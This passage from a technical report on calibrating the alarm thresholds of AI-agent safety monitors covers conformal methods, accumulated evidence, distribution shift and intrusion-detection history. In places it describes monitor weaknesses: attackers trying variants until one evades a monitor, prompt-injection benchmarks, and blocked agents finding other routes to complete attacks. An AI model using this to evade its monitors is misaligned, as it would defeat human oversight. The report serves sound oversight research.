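This arithmetic assumes independent traces. Anthropic's figure of 0.4% on 10,000 tool calls amounts to about 40 false alarms, which would give an interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5% if the calls were independent. But calls from one session share a user, a task and a codebase, so one unusual project can set off many alarms. If sessions contain m calls each and the correlation between the outcomes of two calls in the same session is ρ, then n calls carry about as much information as

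n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 50 calls per session and a correlation of 0.1, for example, 10,000 calls are worth about 1,700, and the interval widens to roughly 0.2% to 0.8%. Collecting more sessions narrows it faster than collecting more calls from the same sessions.

Proxy traffic may also contain some real harm, and a good monitor will give those traces high scores. If five of the ten flagged traces are harmful, the monitor has raised only five false alarms. The threshold is then higher than the ceiling requires, and the monitor will miss harm it could have caught. The developer can check for this with little effort by having someone read the highest-scoring traces before setting the threshold. Harmful traces with low scores hardly affect the result.

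The developer should not set the threshold using the same traces used to tune the monitor. If someone rewrote the monitor's prompt until it stopped flagging certain harmless traces, those traces will score lower than new harmless ones, and a threshold based on their scores will be too low and cause too many false alarms.

### Conformal risk control

A quantile rule can include a correction for the size of the calibration set. Conformal risk control, which Schirmer and colleagues applied to monitoring, makes this correction with very little mathematics. Their scores measure safety, so a low score triggers the alarm. This description reverses the scale so that a high score still indicates suspicious behavior.

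Take n harmless calibration traces and let k be the number whose highest score is above a threshold λ. For a ceiling ε on the false positive rate, the method chooses the lowest λ for which

(n / (n + 1)) × (k / n) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

which simplifies to

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

The extra 1 stands for the next harmless trace. If that trace is exchangeable with the n calibration traces, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when they are all ranked by score. With the threshold at the (k + 1)th-highest calibration score, the new trace triggers an alarm only if it ranks among the top k + 1, which has probability (k + 1)/(n + 1), or less if there are tied scores.

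With 199 harmless calibration traces and a ceiling of 5%, (k + 1)/200 must be at most 0.05, so k, the number of traces above the threshold, can be at most 9. The developer therefore sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score. For a ceiling of 1%, only one trace may lie above the threshold.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, so it can fail if real traffic differs from the calibration data. It doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed or how good the monitor is. A monitor that gave random scores would have the same guarantee but catch only about 5% of attacks.

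Even with exchangeable data, the 5% false positive rate is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so any one set can give a threshold that is too low or too high. In the example with 199 traces, the true false positive rate would fall between about 2.4% and 8.4% for 95% of calibration sets. It would exceed 5% for about 46% of all sets.

A developer has only one calibration set, and may want more protection in case it is unrepresentative. Schirmer and colleagues' second method keeps the false positive rate at or below the ceiling with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It calculates an upper confidence bound on the false positive rate for each threshold, then picks the lowest threshold whose bound is at or below the ceiling.

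If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, the exact chance of seeing four or fewer false alarms in the 199 traces would be 2.7%, and the chance of seeing five or fewer would be 6.4%. So 95% confidence allows at most four, compared with nine under the average guarantee. Schirmer and colleagues use the slightly looser Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which would allow three. The extra assurance requires a higher threshold, which causes more misses.

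Both methods have a minimum sample size. Below it, even a threshold that flags none of the calibration traces fails the test, so the only permitted choice is never to raise an alarm. The minimum for the 95% guarantee in this table comes from the exact calculation:

| Ceiling on false positives | Minimum for a guarantee on average | Minimum for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 harmless traces | 59 |
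| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The last figure is the same 3,000 as before because both are the number of traces that must run without an alarm. At these minimums the threshold depends entirely on the highest-scoring harmless trace, so one strange trace can make the monitor miss most attacks. Larger calibration sets reduce that dependence.

### A single threshold or accumulated evidence

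A single threshold depends only on the highest score in a trace, so an agent can take ten mildly suspicious steps in a row without raising an alarm if each scores just below the threshold. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) developed a method that accumulates evidence over a run. They used it to predict whether an agent would fail at its task, but the same mathematics applies to predicting harm.

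After each step t, the method compares how likely the scores so far would be in a harmful run and in a harmless one:

M_t = p_harmful(s₁, …, s_t) / p_harmless(s₁, …, s_t).

If M_t is 20, the observed scores are 20 times as likely in a harmful run as in a harmless one. In harmless runs, this ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. It starts at 1, never goes below zero, and on average neither rises nor falls. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. A threshold of 20 therefore keeps the false positive rate at or below 5% however long the run lasts, without any calibration data. In general, a threshold of 1/ε keeps the rate at or below ε, a result known as Ville's inequality.

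Nobody knows the two probability distributions in practice, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate their ratio. For each step, they train a simple classifier to predict from the scores so far whether the run will fail. They convert its predicted probability of failure into odds and divide by the odds of failure in the calibration data. Errors in the estimate can break the guarantee. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, a variant of the 1/ε threshold had a false positive rate of 41%, above the 40% ceiling, and it also exceeded its limits on a set of maths problems.

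The full method therefore trains the classifiers on one part of the calibration data and sets the threshold on another. To set the threshold, it applies the exact calculation described above to the highest ratio in each successful run. Splitting the data this way is useful before launch, when the harmful examples are simulated. If the simulated attacks are unrealistic, the classifiers may learn the wrong patterns and miss real attacks, but the false-alarm guarantee still holds because the threshold depends only on harmless runs.

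Sadhuka and colleagues also show why scores that match probabilities aren't enough to limit false alarms. They adjusted a monitor's scores to match observed success rates, then stopped any run whose estimated chance of success fell below the ceiling set for false alarms. The false alarm rate still exceeded that ceiling. Applied to harm, such a rule limits the share of alarms that are false rather than the share of harmless runs that trigger an alarm. Checking after every step raises the false alarm rate further, because a long harmless run has many chances to cross the threshold.

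Results vary on how much better accumulated evidence works than a single threshold. On HotpotQA, with a 40% ceiling on false alarms, Sadhuka and colleagues' method caught 78% of failing runs and flagged 31% of successful ones. A single threshold on the raw scores, set by the same calculation, caught 36% and flagged 12%. That 12% is less than a third of the allowed rate, a wider margin than a few hundred calibration runs would require. The scores may have been too coarse. For the tool-using agents, a language model wrote its probability of success as text, and such answers tend to bunch at a few values. But the single threshold also caught fewer failures on the other datasets they plotted, so coarse scores probably aren't the full explanation.

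Schirmer and colleagues found a smaller difference in performance between the two approaches. In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B worked through maths problems while a separate model scored each step. Claude solved 90% of the problems and Mistral 26%. A single threshold with the high-probability guarantee caught about as many wrong solutions as the full e-valuator method. E-valuator with the simpler 1/ε threshold caught more at strict ceilings, but on Mistral's solutions it exceeded the ceilings of 5% and 10%. In tests on harmful conversations, the full e-valuator method caught the most on one dataset and single thresholds did on the other.

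They also found that single thresholds raised the alarm sooner, about halfway through a wrong solution. But their measure of delay includes only the wrong solutions that a monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches subtler errors late in a solution looks slower than one that misses them. Sadhuka and colleagues had found the opposite on maths problems. With a 30% ceiling, their method stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives.

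In Schirmer and colleagues' experiments, the quality of the scores mattered more than the choice between these methods. When they replaced the step-scoring model with Mistral's own confidence in the words it wrote, the share of errors caught at a 30% ceiling fell from over 90% to around 50%, with a large drop for every monitor. In the conversation tests, single thresholds caught nearly everything when the scoring model had been trained for that dataset. On a different dataset, scored by the general safety classifier Llama Guard, every monitor caught less than 80%.

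These comparisons are of little use to a developer who can tolerate only one false alarm in 1,000 traces, because their false-alarm ceilings are much higher. Neither study tested an agent taking harmful actions. For a first threshold before launch, the single-threshold method has a practical advantage because it needs only harmless traces. E-valuator also needs harmful traces, and enough runs of each length to train a classifier for every step.

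### Too few harmful examples

The developer can enforce a ceiling on the miss rate in the same way, using harmful calibration traces. The developer chooses the highest threshold for which (m + 1)/(n + 1) is within the ceiling, where n is the number of harmful traces and m is the number that fail to trigger an alarm at that threshold. Schirmer and colleagues tested this on the maths problems, and the miss rate stayed within the ceiling. Strict ceilings produced many false alarms, especially on Claude's solutions.

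The difficulty is finding enough harmful examples. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) studied a monitor, called a judge in the paper, that checks each action before it runs. To limit the chance that any harmful action gets through during a run of H steps to at most δ, Ray divided δ equally among the steps. Each harmful action may then have at most a δ/H chance of passing, so the chances over the whole run add up to at most δ.

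To set the threshold, the developer sorts the scores of n harmful actions from lowest to highest, calculates (n + 1)δ/H, and rounds down to a whole number j. The threshold is the jth-lowest score, and the monitor blocks every action that scores at least that much. If there are too few harmful examples, j is zero, which means no score is low enough to be safe and the monitor has to block everything. A shortage of harmless examples has the opposite effect and leaves the monitor unable to raise any alarm.

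Ray tried the procedure on AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden attacks on agents, using 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attackers' goals. Twenty-three judges, a mix of language models and dedicated safety classifiers, scored each item. Ray treated each item as a single action, so H was 1, then repeatedly split the data in half, set the threshold on one half and measured errors on the other. Each half contained only 17 or 18 attackers' goals. With a miss ceiling of 5%, even 18 examples give (18 + 1) × 0.05 = 0.95, which rounds down to zero, so all 23 judges blocked everything.

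At a miss-rate ceiling of 10%, the calculation gives 1, so the lowest-scoring attack in the calibration half sets the threshold. With that threshold, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of harmless tasks. At a 20% ceiling, its measured miss rate was 13.8%, but the upper confidence bound was 26.4%, too high to confirm that it met the ceiling. Ray tested four ceilings for each judge, for a total of 92 combinations. The judge blocked everything in 24 of them, and the upper bound was within the ceiling in 26. In the other 42, the measured miss rate was within the ceiling but the upper bound was above it.

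The judges saw only the instructions, not the events that led up to them. A monitor that reads the full trace might separate the two groups better and block fewer harmless tasks. It would still need at least 19 harmful examples for a 5% ceiling, because that minimum doesn't depend on how good the monitor is.

More examples make it possible to set a usable threshold, but they don't make a weak monitor accurate. Ray also used AgentHarm, a benchmark with 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless ones. With the miss rate capped at 10%, GPT-4o mini missed 5% of the harmful tasks and blocked 44% of the harmless ones. It blocked as few as 5% of the harmless tasks only when the cap was raised to 30%, and it then missed 25% of the harmful ones.

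Long runs make the requirement much stricter. To keep the chance of any harmful action getting through below 5% over 20 steps, the chance at each step must be limited to 0.25%, which requires at least 399 harmful examples. A 100-step run requires at least 1,999. The calculation is cautious because it allows for a harmful action at every step, and most runs contain far fewer.

Ray describes an alternative that treats a whole run as one example and counts it as a miss if any harmful action in it gets past the monitor. A 5% ceiling then requires at least 19 runs, whatever their length. But whole calibration runs must be exchangeable with future ones, including in length and in how often harm occurs. A developer who has only simulated runs is unlikely to know either of these for future runs.

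The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's 52 real overeager actions. For a ceiling of 5% per action, 53 × 0.05 is 2.65, which rounds down to 2, so the second-lowest score would set the threshold. For a ceiling of 1%, 53 × 0.01 is 0.53, which rounds down to zero, so none of the 52 scores could set the threshold. Thousands of simulated attacks would allow much lower ceilings, but only for attacks like the simulated ones.

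Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next, so a developer who calibrates on traces recorded without a monitor has no examples of those later actions. Ray ran an agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes with and without a blocking monitor at a fixed threshold. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but the monitor blocked 78% of the agent's tool calls and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. In a separate comparison of 389 matched episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the monitor and 5 succeeded only with it. In those five, blocking one action led the agent to take other actions that completed the attack.

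### Thresholds set on public chat logs

Anthropic has published an unusual comparison between rates on proxy data and rates in real use. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe four systems that stop a chatbot from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They used WildChat to set most of the thresholds, then reported how often each system refused requests in Anthropic's own traffic:

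| System | How they set the threshold | Refusals in production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 0.1% refusals on WildChat | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 0.1% refusals on WildChat | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Second stage alone flags 0.1% of WildChat; first stage flags the vast majority of red-team examples | 0.036% |
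| Final system, with a probe as the first stage | The paper does not specify | 0.050% |

For the first two systems, the rates in production were 27% and 62% lower than the rate set on WildChat. The public logs would therefore be useful to a developer with no traffic, since they gave the right order of magnitude and erred on the cautious side. But this result comes from chat conversations and from classifiers for a narrow subject that rarely comes up in ordinary use. A coding agent's commands look nothing like WildChat, so the logs would predict its false alarms much less accurately.

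Nobody labelled the traffic, so the refusal rates include correct refusals as well as false alarms, and they don't measure how many harmful requests got through.

The two-stage cascade, like Anthropic's coding monitor, has a first stage that uses little computation and passes suspicious cases to a more accurate second stage. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't affect the user, so the cost rule favours a low threshold there. Cunningham and colleagues set this threshold using red-team data, which are attacks by people paid or employed to break the system. The threshold that sent nearly all of these attacks to the second stage also sent about 10% of ordinary traffic there.

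An attack escapes a cascade if either stage misses it. If the first stage catches 98% of attacks and the second catches 90% of those, the cascade catches about 88%. Because both stages must flag a request before it is refused, a cascade can't refuse more than its second stage would alone, so the 0.036% refusal rate in production doesn't directly test a 0.1% threshold.

Kramár and colleagues used a different cascade, with two thresholds on the score from a probe that needs little compute. The system lets a request through if its score is below the lower threshold, flags it immediately if the score is above the upper one, and sends it to a language model if the score is in between. Sending 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. Moving the thresholds further apart uses more compute,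 so a developer can also choose them to stay within a compute limit.

In Anthropic's final system, a probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then bases its decision on a weighted combination of their scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in shadow mode from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, recording its verdicts on real traffic without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of that traffic. They don't explain how they set its thresholds, so this figure doesn't show what a 0.1% threshold on WildChat would flag in production.

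Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the first generation, but the two figures are hard to compare. The earlier figure was the increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, which gives an interval of roughly 0.2% to 0.6%. The earlier system also covered only chemical weapons, guarded a different model, and had a false-alarm limit of 0.5% on longer WildChat conversations. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the old design and set it to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, it refused 0.073% of production traffic. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from a stricter limit on false alarms.

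Better classifiers should catch more attacks at a similar false positive rate, and there is weak evidence that the final system does. Red-teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the rebuilt old design, or about 0.019 per thousand. In the final system they found one in 198,000 queries, or 0.005 per thousand. A single finding is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.028 per thousand, so the difference could be due to chance. The efficiency gain is much clearer, because the final system needed 3.5% of the old design's additional computation.

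## What guarantees survive when real data differ

The conformal guarantee requires synthetic and real traces to be exchangeable. If they are, nobody can tell them apart better than chance, but the realism tests described earlier show that language models often can. A threshold computed on synthetic traces therefore has no guarantee on real ones unless the developer assumes something about how the two differ.

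Small differences between calibration data and real data can be enough to break a monitor's false-alarm guarantee. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a text-similarity monitor on replies from two models. During calibration, the threshold flagged none of 192 harmless replies from either model. If those replies had been independent, zero alarms would have put the false-alarm rate below about 1.6% with 95% confidence. After the request templates and source formats changed, the monitor flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's.

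An unlucky calibration set can look like a shift, but it doesn't explain a failure reported in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026). When a probe was calibrated on AgentDojo, its false positive rate was at most 8.9% with 95% confidence, below the 10% ceiling. On separate AgentDojo test data, the probe flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%). If the calibration and test sets had been exchangeable, a result that bad would have occurred less than 0.2% of the time.

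Building a dataset the same way twice doesn't guarantee the same distribution either. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) cites researchers who built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks by repeating the original procedure. Error rates on the new sets were 50% to 100% higher than the published ones.

### Shifts in harmless use, harmful behaviour and the base rate

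Real traffic can differ from the calibration data in three ways, each with its own effect. If harmless traces score higher than expected, the false positive rate rises. If harmful traces score lower, the miss rate rises. If harm is merely rarer or more common, only precision changes. The table applies each change to the invented monitor from the earlier worked example, with 100 harmful actions in a million:

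| Change in real use | False positive rate | Miss rate | Precision | Alarms per million actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10% | 0.9% | 10,089 |
| Harmless actions score higher | 2% | 10% | 0.4% | 20,088 |
| Harmful actions score lower | 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 10,049 |
| Harm is ten times rarer | 1% | 10% | 0.09% | 10,009 |

Reviewers would notice the first change at once because their workload doubles, but the alarm count would not reveal the other two.

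A guarantee on false positives requires only that future harmless traces resemble the harmless calibration traces, so it holds under any change in the base rate or in how attackers behave. *ConformalGuard* (2026) sets thresholds for language models that screen emails for phishing. Its ceiling on false positives applies only to legitimate emails, so the share of phishing in the mail doesn't affect the guarantee. On test emails from the same distribution as the calibration set, the method stayed within a 1% ceiling, while the alternatives missed that target by about 1.2 percentage points on average.

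A guarantee about how often a monitor misses harmful actions depends on the harmful examples used to calibrate it. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes a monitor that flags citations that don't support the claims attached to them. Whether its guarantee held on new data depended on how hard the bad citations in the calibration set were to spot. Recalibrating on examples from deployment restored the guarantee, but the monitor then sent more good citations to reviewers. A guarantee calibrated on simulated attacks may also fail if those attacks are easier to spot than real ones.

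The scores can also shift because the monitor has changed. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models while varying temperature, which controls how random the output is, and quantisation, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory. Even with the same tasks, these changes could shift the scores enough to undermine the calibration. A developer who calibrates a full-precision monitor and deploys a quantised copy should therefore recalibrate it.

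### The total variation bound

The simplest guarantee under shift uses the total variation distance between simulated and real harmless traces. This distance, d, is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of traces:

d = max over sets A of |P_real(A) − P_simulated(A)|.

The traces that score above the threshold are one such set, so

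real false positive rate ≤ simulated false positive rate + d.

If the simulated rate is 0.1% and d is 1%, the real rate can be as high as 1.1%, eleven times the target. A team that expected 20 false alarms a day from 20,000 harmless runs could face 220.

A single ordinary-sounding mismatch can reach that limit. Suppose some customers ask the agent to scan their own networks for weaknesses, which is harmless but always triggers the monitor. Scanning makes up 0.05% of the calibration traces and 1.05% of real use, so d is 1%. During calibration, scanning accounts for half of the permitted 0.1% false positive rate, and nothing looks wrong. In real use, it raises the false positive rate to 1.1%.

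Low targets are the most fragile because the bound adds d to the simulated rate, however small that rate is. With d at 1%:

| Ceiling on false positives | Highest real rate if calibrated to the ceiling | Simulated rate needed to keep the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% (1.1 times the ceiling) | 9% |
| 5% | 6% (1.2 times) | 4% |
| 1% | 2% (2 times) | 0% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% (11 times) | Impossible |

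A low target also places the threshold among the strangest harmless traces, which a simulation is least likely to get right.

The developer doesn't know d and needs real traces to measure it. Comparing scores is enough, because the distance between two distributions of scores can't exceed the distance between the distributions of traces that produced them. But small samples differ by chance even when they come from the same source. If scores are spread evenly over ten values, two such samples of 1,000 traces will differ by about 5%. Showing that d is below 1% would take tens of thousands of real traces, whereas about 3,000 harmless real traces with no alarms would directly support a false positive rate below 0.1%. The bound is therefore more useful for warning about low targets than for setting a threshold.

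### Reweighting the calibration traces

If real use contains the same kinds of trace as the simulation in different proportions, the developer can correct for this by weighting the calibration traces. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration example x the weight

w(x) = probability of x in real use / probability of x in the calibration data.

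This ratio is called the density ratio. Applied to false alarms, the method chooses the lowest threshold λ for which

(W(λ) + w) / (W + w) ≤ ε,

where W(λ) is the total weight of the calibration traces that score above λ, W is the total weight of all of them, w is the weight of the trace being judged, and ε is the ceiling. If every weight is 1, this becomes the earlier rule, (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

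In the scanning example, each scanning trace has a weight of 21 and every other trace has a weight of 0.99. Five of the 10,000 calibration traces involve scanning. At a ceiling of 0.1%, the traces above the threshold can have a total weight of only about 9 when the monitor judges an ordinary trace. One scanning trace exceeds that, so the threshold must be above all five.

When the monitor judges a scanning trace, w is 21, and 21/10,021 is already more than 0.1%. No threshold meets the ceiling, so the monitor has to let the trace through, along with any attack disguised as scanning. To flag any scanning trace, the monitor would need a calibration set of about 21,000 traces instead of the usual 999. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) uses an example with the same ratio and notes that scaling bounds by the largest weight effectively makes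 the calibration set 21 times smaller.

The developer needs some real traces to estimate the weights, but they can be unlabeled. Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish calibration examples from real ones. If it gives an example a probability p of being real, the example's weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). They tested this on 1,503 measurements of aircraft-wing noise. After an artificial shift in the data, prediction intervals designed to contain the true value 90% of the time contained it only 82.2% of the time. Using the true weights raised this to 90.8%, and using estimated weights raised it to 91.0%.

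Uneven weights leave fewer effective examples. A common estimate of their number is

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Results varied more from one calibration set to another after weighting, by about as much as this smaller sample size would predict.

The method is harder to apply to language-model monitors because text has far more than five dimensions. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried it on four classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content. Leong estimated the ratios from the classifiers' embeddings, the lists of 768 to 4,096 numbers with which they represent text. For three of the four classifiers, the estimator separated the 300 calibration prompts perfectly from the new ones. All 300 therefore received the minimum weight of 0.1, which marks a prompt as least like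 the new data. Equal weights change almost nothing, so the correction failed. A developer who checked only the effective sample size would have missed the failure, because it was 300, its best possible value.

The estimator can find differences where none exist. Leong randomly split prompts from a single source into two groups and trained the estimator to tell them apart using one classifier's embeddings. It was 94% accurate on the prompts it had trained on but close to chance on other prompts.

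With the embeddings compressed to 32 numbers, the method's set of plausible labels for Meta's Llama Guard included the true label for 88.5% of prompts, up from 55.5% and close to the 90% target. At 128 numbers, the weights collapsed again. Leong measured this improvement on only one kind of shift, with calibration prompts that were all harmless and new prompts that were all harmful. The weighted method assumes that the relation between a prompt and its label stays the same, so these figures don't show that its guarantee holds.

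Weighting by broad categories avoids most of this difficulty. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a hospital that shares only the proportion of its patients with some characteristic, which is enough to compute the weights if patients are otherwise alike within each group. A developer could similarly weight each type of task by its forecast share of real use divided by its share of the simulation. This is possible before launch because it needs only a usage forecast, not real traces. The weighting corrects the mix of tasks but not unrealistic traces within a task type.

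If nobody has recorded the categories, a classifier can estimate them. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested this on detecting hallucinations, false statements made by language models. Both the adapted and the standard method caught close to the target share of hallucinations, but the standard method's results varied more.

### Allowing for the worst shift of a given size

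Without real traces, a developer can guess how large the shift might be and choose a threshold whose guarantee holds for every shift up to that size. Cauchois and colleagues proved that a stricter quantile of the calibration scores is enough. If the guess is a total variation distance d, the developer calibrates to a false positive rate of ε − d to keep the rate after the shift within ε. When d is as large as ε, no threshold works.

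The chi-squared divergence, another measure of shift, can allow lower targets. It is half the average of (w − 1)² over the calibration distribution, so it grows quickly when a rare kind of trace becomes much more common. If the divergence is at most ρ and the simulated false positive rate is a, the real rate is at most

a + √(2ρa(1 − a)).

In the scanning example, 2ρ is about 0.2. To keep the real false alarm rate below 0.1% under any shift of that size, the developer would have to calibrate to about 0.0005%, or one false alarm in 200,000 harmless traces. This would require at least 200,000 calibration traces, and the high threshold would let more attacks through. A threshold exists here, unlike under the total variation bound, because a finite chi-squared divergence rules out real traces of kinds that never appear in the simulation.

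Other methods are less conservative because they assume more about the shift. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) separates changes in the inputs from changes in how outcomes depend on them, whereas Cauchois and colleagues guard against the worst combination of both. *When Environments Shift* (2026) discusses the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which allows every score to change slightly and a small share of scores to change by any amount. It suits cases where all harmless traces score slightly lower in simulation than in real data, a difference that total variation can treat as very large.

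All of these guarantees require the guessed shift to be at least as large as the real one. As a heuristic for choosing the guess, Cauchois and colleagues suggest finding sizeable subsets of the calibration data with unusually bad scores and requiring the guarantee to hold there too. For a monitor, this could mean setting the threshold on the type of harmless task that causes the most false alarms. A threshold that keeps the false alarm rate within the ceiling for each task type also does so for any mix of them. But every subset comes from the simulation, so the heuristic can't measure differences between simulated and real traces of the same type.

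### Calibration from a robot simulator

Robotics engineers also have to calibrate monitors before deployment. In runtime verification, a program checks a running system against a formal rule, such as a speed limit near people. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) predicted whether a system would break such a rule later in its run. They calibrated the prediction errors on simulated runs and allowed for a total variation distance of up to ε between the distributions of simulated and real runs.

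The target was a guarantee that holds in at least 80% of runs. In one test, the random noise added to an aircraft's altitude had a standard deviation of 3 feet in the original version and 3.5 feet in the deployed version. The estimated distance between the two sets of prediction errors was 14.2%. The robust version of the most direct method reached the 80% target, and the ordinary version did not.

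Another test used a robot arm that moves a box. In the deployed version, the range of starting positions was shifted by one centimetre in two directions. This shift makes the distributions of starting positions differ by about 10%, although Zhao and colleagues estimated a distance of only 5.1% between the direct method's prediction errors. With a 5% failure target, the method could not have given a useful guarantee in either test, because ε would have been larger than the target.

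These experiments show that the correction works in the easy case, when ε is known. The "deployed" runs were also simulated, and Zhao and colleagues used hundreds of them to estimate ε. They describe ε as a parameter that engineers would tune in practice. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extended the method to drone swarms in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* and acknowledged that engineers often don't know ε exactly beforehand.

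Related trials suggest that the damage from a mismatch can range from almost none to a great deal. *ConfGuard* (2026) monitors language-model agents that plan machine maintenance, and is calibrated to escalate at most 5% of harmless cases on average. When simulated machines wore out in the same pattern during calibration and use, the rate was between 2.1% and 3.4%. When the calibration machines wore out smoothly and the later ones switched between regimes, the rate averaged 4.0% but reached 6.1% in one of ten repetitions. No theorem guaranteed that this average would stay within the limit, and it did so because the threshold had some slack.

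*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) studied monitors for robots controlled by AI models. One conformal method met its false-positive target in 57% to 71% of runs on familiar tasks but in at most 21% on new ones. The result on familiar tasks is unsurprising because the method's guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, but the drop on new tasks is evidence of distribution shift. A stricter method, Learn-then-Test, met the target in far more runs and returned no threshold when the calibration data couldn't support one. This protects against too little data or a weak monitor, but not against a change in tasks that the calibration data don't reflect.

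There is little evidence that robust methods work for monitors of language-model agents. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) proposed these methods for models facing novel or adversarial prompts but reported no experiments. Leong's trial tested weighting on prompt classifiers and did not cover worst-case thresholds or agents' actions.

### Attackers who adapt and harms nobody simulated

These repairs all assume that the real distribution stays within fixed limits, but an attacker who can test the monitor can push it outside them. If a monitor catches 90% of simulated attacks, an attacker can try variations until one gets through, then use only that one. The real miss rate becomes 100%, and the total variation distance between simulated and real attacks is at least 90%. A developer who allowed for a distance that large would have to block nearly everything.

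Weighting the simulated data also fails against an attacker who adapts, because the weights describe attacks already seen and the attacker can switch to another after the developer updates them. If the successful attack is rare in the simulated set, its weight is very large and the effective sample size becomes very small. If the attack is absent from the set, no weight can represent it.

The drone-swarm experiments included a hostile drone that deliberately ignored its instructions, but it followed one pattern of behaviour and did not study the monitor for weaknesses. The researchers treated this behaviour as a bounded shift.

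Ray considers an attacker who can reword what the monitor reads, within limits. The guarantee then needs an extra margin to cover the largest change in score that the rewording can cause. The unknown is now the attacker's power instead of the size of a distribution shift, and an attacker with more freedom than the developer assumed can still evade the monitor. Searching for attacks can show that the margin is too small but can't prove that it is large enough.

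A new kind of harm can defeat the guarantee without any attacker. The agents in Anthropic's four security-exercise incidents did not adapt to a monitor, but the company's earlier tests had not anticipated what they did. If a share u of real harm belongs to kinds absent from the simulation, and the monitor misses a share m of the familiar kinds, the total miss rate can be as high as

(1 − u)m + u.

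If a monitor misses 10% of simulated attacks and half of real harm is of kinds not simulated, it could miss anywhere from 5% to 55% of real harm. Simulating more attacks of the familiar kinds would make the 10% estimate more precise, but the share of real harm that is unfamiliar would remain unknown.

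## What intrusion detection learned from simulated traffic

Intrusion detectors are programs that watch a computer network for break-ins, and their developers have tested them on simulated attacks since the 1990s. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran the two best-documented tests, in 1998 and 1999, for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The laboratory published the traffic, and other researchers used it for years. In *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) compared the simulated traffic with traffic from a real server and found that many successful detections depended on unintended features of the simulation.

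### How the DARPA tests simulated an air base

For the 1999 test, the Lincoln team built an isolated network for a fictional air base. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) describes how programs simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers who browsed websites, exchanged mail and logged in to remote computers, mostly during working hours. The team matched the number of connections per day, the mix of services and the rate of mistyped passwords to measurements from one real base. It then launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types, mainly against four computers. Because the base was fictional, the attacks disrupted nobody's work and the team could publish the traffic without exposing private mail.

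Eight organisations entered 18 detectors. They had three weeks of traffic for development, then submitted scored alarms for two further weeks of traffic. The evaluators compared detectors at a threshold that allowed at most ten false alarms a day. Mahoney and Chan report that the top four caught between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect. Since applying this limit required knowing which alarms were false, the figures measure what each detector could do with a well-chosen threshold, but not whether its developer could have chosen that threshold beforehand.

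Lippmann and colleagues warned that a detector's false alarm rate on this traffic might not match its rate at any real site. Finding the real rate would take further measurements on data that the team could not publish.

### McHugh's critique

All of a detector's false alarms come from harmless traffic, so simulated harmless traffic has to trigger them about as often as real traffic would. McHugh focused on the 1998 test in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) and found no published evidence that the test's simulated traffic did so.

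Lippmann and colleagues on the Lincoln team chose the frequency of certain words in simulated mail, remote sessions and file transfers so that ASIM, a detector the Air Force already used, would raise false alarms about as often as it did in real operation. But matching word frequencies gives no assurance about the false alarm rate of a detector that looks at other parts of the traffic. Similarly, a developer might adjust synthetic agent traces until one monitor's false positive rate matches its rate on proxy data, then find that a different monitor's rates don't match.

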